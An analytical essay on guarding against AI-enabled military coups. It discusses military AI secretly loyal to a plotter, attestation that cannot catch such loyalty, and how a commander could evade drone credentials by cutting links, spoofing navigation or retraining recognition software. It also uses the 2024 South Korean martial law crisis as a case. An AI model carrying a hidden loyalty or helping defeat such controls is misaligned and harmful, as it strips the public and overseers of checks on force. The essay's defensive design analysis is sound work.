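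A check that fails closed could help someone plotting a coup. Davidson points out that if 10 per cent of military AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90 per cent defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis, the coup could succeed because nobody would block it. Similarly, if someone has removed the check from 1,000 of an army's 10,000 drones, and the other 9,000 lock when their approver objects, the plotter has the only drones that work.

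### Weapons that refuse illegal orders

One remedy is to design the machine to refuse illegal orders. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) call agents "AI henchmen" if they are loyal to their principal and obey the law only when breaking it would get the principal into trouble. These agents lack the conscience and fear of prison that may lead a human official to refuse an illegal order. Lawsuits afterwards are a poor substitute because immunity rules protect governments and their officials. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want governments to use only agents designed to refuse illegal orders, and to test them before deployment. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that the agents should obey the law even when instructed not to.

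A weapon that makes this judgement on board can still make it when the radio link is cut. That is an advantage over a remote veto, but the weapon still needs the facts. On 3 December 2024, the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at 22:27. CSIS's *Yoon Declares Martial Law in South Korea* explains that the constitution allows this in a war or national emergency, and that the country had seen 16 declarations since 1948. At 23:00, a law-following drone would have had to determine whether there was an emergency. At 01:02 the next morning, parliament demanded an end to martial law, but a drone out of contact would not have received that information.

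A commander can also lie to the machine. In a hypothetical case from *Law-Following AI*, a prison warden forges a doctor's note, and the pharmacy withholds a prisoner's medicine. A drone that receives a commander's forged report of armed invaders outside parliament can likewise do what the commander wants without breaking the law.

Another obstacle is that small drones run much simpler software than the agents O'Keefe and colleagues have in mind. Those agents can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, while a small drone's recognition software labels objects such as trucks. For now, legal judgement of that quality would fit more naturally in the headquarters software that drafts orders and target lists. If that software refused, an officer loyal to the commander could bypass it by typing the coordinates into the drones by hand.

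Legal scholars also disagree about how strictly a machine should obey the law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, ask whether it should follow a statute's wording or its purpose, and note that people often resent perfect enforcement, even when they approve of the law. Davidson's interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a more basic concern, that the United States began with an illegal act. Davidson agreed that a design should block egregious coups without making today's rules permanent.

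The forecast *AI 2027*, which O'Keefe and colleagues quote, suggests that in a truly ambiguous crisis military AI could take no part and leave the matter to human soldiers. That is sensible only if every system abstains and enough human soldiers remain to affect the outcome. Otherwise the result is Davidson's case, in which 90 per cent of the machines are idle and the rest work for the plotter.

Davidson also suggests putting two AI systems from different companies in each robot, with one controlling it and the other able to shut it down. If each had a 5 per cent chance of a secret loyalty to a plotter, independently of the other, both would have one in only 0.25 per cent of cases. A president who could give orders to both companies would destroy that independence. Attestation doesn't help against a secret loyalty, because a drone running the approved software passes the check even if the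 loyalty was built into that software. Whoever has the robot may also be able to remove the second system, as drone owners removed DJI's flight limits.

### A veto outside the chain of command

Several proposals from 2026 would give people the power to refuse. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) recommends that institutions have a legally protected veto over the transfer and deployment of AI when they identify a credible risk, such as militarization or a breach of international law. The veto does not cover research or publication. It applies before an army has the system, so it would not stop a president from misusing a system the army had already acquired lawfully.

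*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026), which concerns systems already in use, calls for designs in which a model's output can never trigger force directly and authorized staff can reject that output without disrupting the work. But its aim is to keep the state in control of its AI, which protects a defence ministry from its supplier more than it protects the public from the ministry, since the commander is in charge of the staff who may reject the output.

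*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country should insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons, because otherwise machines without compassion would control them. It also raises the question of whether military AI can allow the kind of human disobedience that mattered in nuclear history.

To cover every use of force, an outside body would have to approve the weapons' use. For example, a panel of judges and legislators from several parties could hold the private key that signs each drone's credential. The commander would choose the targets, but the drones would work only while the panel consented.

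### The disconnection argument

Such a panel could refuse in seconds over a working link. The difficulty is that the commander can switch the link off. The following argument is reasoning from how radio links work, not a result from the coup literature:

1. A weapon learns about its link only from what its receiver picks up. When its own side switches off the transmitter, it hears silence. When an enemy jams it, it hears noise, but its own side can produce the same noise with a jammer of its own.
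2. The weapon therefore cannot tell who caused the blackout, and must behave the same way in both cases.
3. Whoever controls the transmitter, or can unscrew the antenna, can start a blackout at will and so put the weapon into its offline mode.
4. If the offline mode permits force, the commander can avoid the live veto by cutting the link.
5. If the offline mode forbids force, an enemy can disarm the weapon by jamming it.

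A weapon may perform the same acts offline whether an enemy jams its link or a plotter cuts it. Engineers therefore cannot permit more offline acts for the army without also permitting them for the plotter. They can only look for acts that an army needs in a war but a plotter does not need at home, and limit the weapon to those when it is offline.

A separate transmitter or satellite run by the panel would make disconnection harder, because the commander would have to jam the army's own drones or cover their antennas. More people would have to take part and more would notice, but if it worked, the drones would still switch to their offline mode.

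### Twenty days, one day and six hours

On day 0, the panel signs 30-day credentials for 10,000 drones. On day 10, the president orders the drones to surround parliament, and the panel withdraws its consent. Any drone that received the withdrawal would lock at once, so the commander has already switched off the transmitters. All 10,000 can keep working for up to 20 more days.

Twenty days is long by the standards of coups. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011), which presents the main dataset of coup attempts, counts an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Some other lists require a month. These thresholds classify attempts and do not measure how long the struggle takes, which can be much shorter. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days. The South Korean attempt described in ABC News' *6 hours of anger,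 bravery and defiance* lasted six hours, and 20 days is 80 times as long.

If credentials last 24 hours, the panel can lock every drone within a day by refusing to sign new ones. A day is still four times as long as the night in Seoul, and a plotter would start just after a renewal to get all of it. But the drones would lock six days before the attempt met Powell and Thyne's definition of success, so the plotter would have one day to persuade everyone else that the outcome was settled.

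A credential signed just before the declaration would have had to expire in less than two hours and 35 minutes to lock the drones before the South Korean parliament voted. By the *R* + *B* bound, a two-hour credential renewed every hour survives only one hour of jamming, so any enemy that could jam the fleet for longer could disarm it. The 24-hour credential, renewed hourly, fails after 23 hours without contact.

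Short-lived credentials also make the panel powerful. It could disarm the army in the middle of a war by withholding its signature for a day, so an enemy would have good reason to bribe, threaten or bomb its members. Short lifetimes also don't help much against an executive coup that takes years. A leader who has already filled the courts and the legislature with supporters can do the same to the panel, which will then keep renewing the credentials.

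### Short credentials at home, long ones abroad

Law-following design and paired systems are published proposals, while the idea of restricting offline use by place, number or target is inferred from how credentials work.

An army is most likely to meet heavy jamming abroad, while a coup plotter needs weapons in the capital. The panel could therefore sign two credentials for each drone, one valid anywhere for 24 hours and one valid for 30 days but only outside the country. A drone that lost contact could then work for up to a month abroad but would lock within a day at home.

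The weak point is how the drone determines its location. An enemy has to spoof satellite navigation from a distance, but a commander can do it in a hangar before take-off, with a small transmitter beside the drone. Navigation that uses a camera to recognise landmarks is harder to spoof, unless the commander's technicians replace the drone's map.

The panel could avoid using location data by signing long credentials only for units it has seen leave the country. But if a brigade ships out on day 0 and comes home on day 5, its drones' credentials will still be valid for 25 days. The panel would have to inspect the drones at the port and delete the long credentials. The commander could refuse to let the inspectors in, though that refusal would at least be public.

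The scheme is worst suited to a country that has to fight on its own soil, as Ukraine does. Such a country needs long-lasting credentials for weapons used at home, and a leader who wants them for other reasons can claim that an invasion is coming. The scheme can also fail where the capital is close to the border. Seoul is about 50 kilometres from North Korea, so a drone with a range of 200 kilometres that guards the border can also reach parliament.

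### Small batches

The panel could instead limit how many drones have valid credentials at once. If it signs *n* new 30-day credentials a day, up to 30*n* drones can be usable at any time, so it could sign at most 16 a day to keep the number below 500. With 24-hour credentials, it could renew the same 500 every day and refuse the rest.

But a coup may not need more than 500 drones. *1,500 troops, 100 military vehicles, 12 helicopters deployed* reports Defence Ministry figures for the force used in Seoul, which had 107 vehicles and more than 10,000 rounds of live ammunition. A batch too small to be useful against one parliament building would be too small for most wars. The panel would also depend on the commander to say how many drones the army needs, and would find it hard to refuse a request for 5,000 more during a border crisis.

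Batches work better for one-way drones during a war, because the army uses the drones up. If the panel replaces only drones it can confirm were launched at the enemy, the stock at home stays small.

### Limits on offline targets

The offline mode could let weapons defend against incoming missiles and drones or attack military equipment, but not attack people. An army that lost its link could then still stop tanks, while a plotter who cut the link could not use the weapons to shoot protesters. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) gives a separate reason to exclude crowds. Autonomous weapons would struggle to navigate protests, it argues, because they cannot read subtle signs of what people intend.

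This limit still lets the plotter attack many targets. Troops who come to defend parliament arrive in military vehicles, which the drones may attack. A defensive gun on the roof of a captured radio station will fire at the helicopters sent to retake it. The limit therefore protects unarmed people better than it protects the soldiers on their side, and it protects even unarmed people incompletely, because people stand close to vehicles. ABC News describes police in Seoul clearing protesters from around a vehicle and then running beside it to keep the route open.

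The new weak point is the recognition software. Whoever retrains it can make it classify a city bus as a troop carrier, so the panel would also have to approve each version of the model.

A plotter may also get what they want without firing. Davidson notes that coups often involve no bloodshed, because a visible show of force is enough. A crowd in the street cannot tell by looking whether a drone is able to fire.

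### Records for a later trial

A drone can keep a signed log of its orders, its targets and every time it lost contact, for a court or parliament to examine afterwards. They might learn from it that a commander disconnected 10,000 drones when no enemy was nearby. The Senate's draft defence bill would require something similar for targeting decisions.

The log is useful only if someone independent survives to read it. After a failed coup, a court can act quickly. According to the encyclopaedia article *2024 South Korean martial law crisis*, a court found Yoon guilty of insurrection on 19 February 2026 and sentenced him to life in prison. But a plotter who succeeds appoints the investigators and can destroy the drones. The *Proceedings* add that a leader may promise pardons in advance.

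Logs may therefore deter junior officers more than the leader. A technician who disables a check does not know whether the coup will succeed, and a record with their name on it could send them to prison if it fails. The drones would have to send copies of the record to the panel before the link went down to keep the commander from erasing it, and records of anything that happened later would exist only on board.

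### Locks and people

Sceptics of all these schemes can point to Seoul, where soldiers, lawmakers and crowds thwarted martial law in 2024 without any lock on a weapon. I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* describes how Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, ordered to bring the lawmakers out of parliament, told his troops not to cross the bridge towards it. Soldiers sent to take servers from the election commission thought the order illegal and passed the time eating instant noodles at a convenience store, according to The Korea Times (2024). They left without the servers. BusinessWorld says the unanimous vote by lawmakers who had defied police and special forces was central to the failure of martial law.

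Ghiotto (2025), in *(Un)lawful Orders*, argues that the military should be the final check on an American president, now that the Supreme Court has granted presidents broad immunity from prosecution. On this view, money and effort should go into military law, training and protecting those who refuse unlawful orders. A lock is unnecessary if enough people refuse, and the leader can order technicians to remove it if everyone obeys.

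That argument is persuasive for an army of people. But an automated force would abolish the posts that the colonel and the soldiers at the noodle counter held, so their refusals are also a reason to keep people in those posts. Locks and people are also only partly alternatives, because one of the most useful refusals that night came from a man who operated an authorization check.

The helicopters carrying special forces needed Colonel Kim Moon-sang's approval to cross Seoul's airspace. I-CONnect reports that he refused three times because those requesting approval would not say clearly what the flight was for. Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that the helicopters had to circle before entering. They reached parliament at 23:40, which was 40 minutes late by I-CONnect's account. Lawmakers requested the lifting of martial law 82 minutes later. Without the delay, the troops would have arrived about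 two hours before that request. Nobody can know whether the vote would still have taken place, but I-CONnect credits the refusals with giving lawmakers time to arrive.

Nothing physically prevented the pilots from flying on. The check worked because they respected it and because someone with no part in the plan had to be asked. A cryptographic lock could help enforce such a rule and make breaking it slow and conspicuous.

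Removing the check from a drone might take a technician two hours. At that rate, 100 technicians working around the clock would need more than eight days to unlock 10,000 drones. If each technician independently had a 2 per cent chance of reporting the plot, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one did. If they started only when the panel stopped signing credentials, they could unlock 1,200 drones before the last 24-hour credential expired. A patient plotter would do better to have five trusted technicians secretly unlock 500 drones over the same eight days, with about a 10 per cent chance that at least one reported it. Regular attestation to the panel would make that riskier, because the altered drones would fail attestation or stop sending reports.

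The disconnection argument also applies more to the drones than to the people watching them. A drone cannot distinguish an enemy jammer from its own side's off switch, but the panel can telephone an air base, ask whether anyone is under attack, and notice that 10,000 drones stopped reporting on a peaceful evening. If Singh is right that officers back whoever they expect to win, the panel should announce as widely as it can that the drones have stopped reporting and when their credentials expire. An officer who expects the plotter's drones to lock tomorrow night has a reason not to join the plot today. The plotter would reply that technicians had already removed the locks, and the crowd outside parliament could not check whether this was true.
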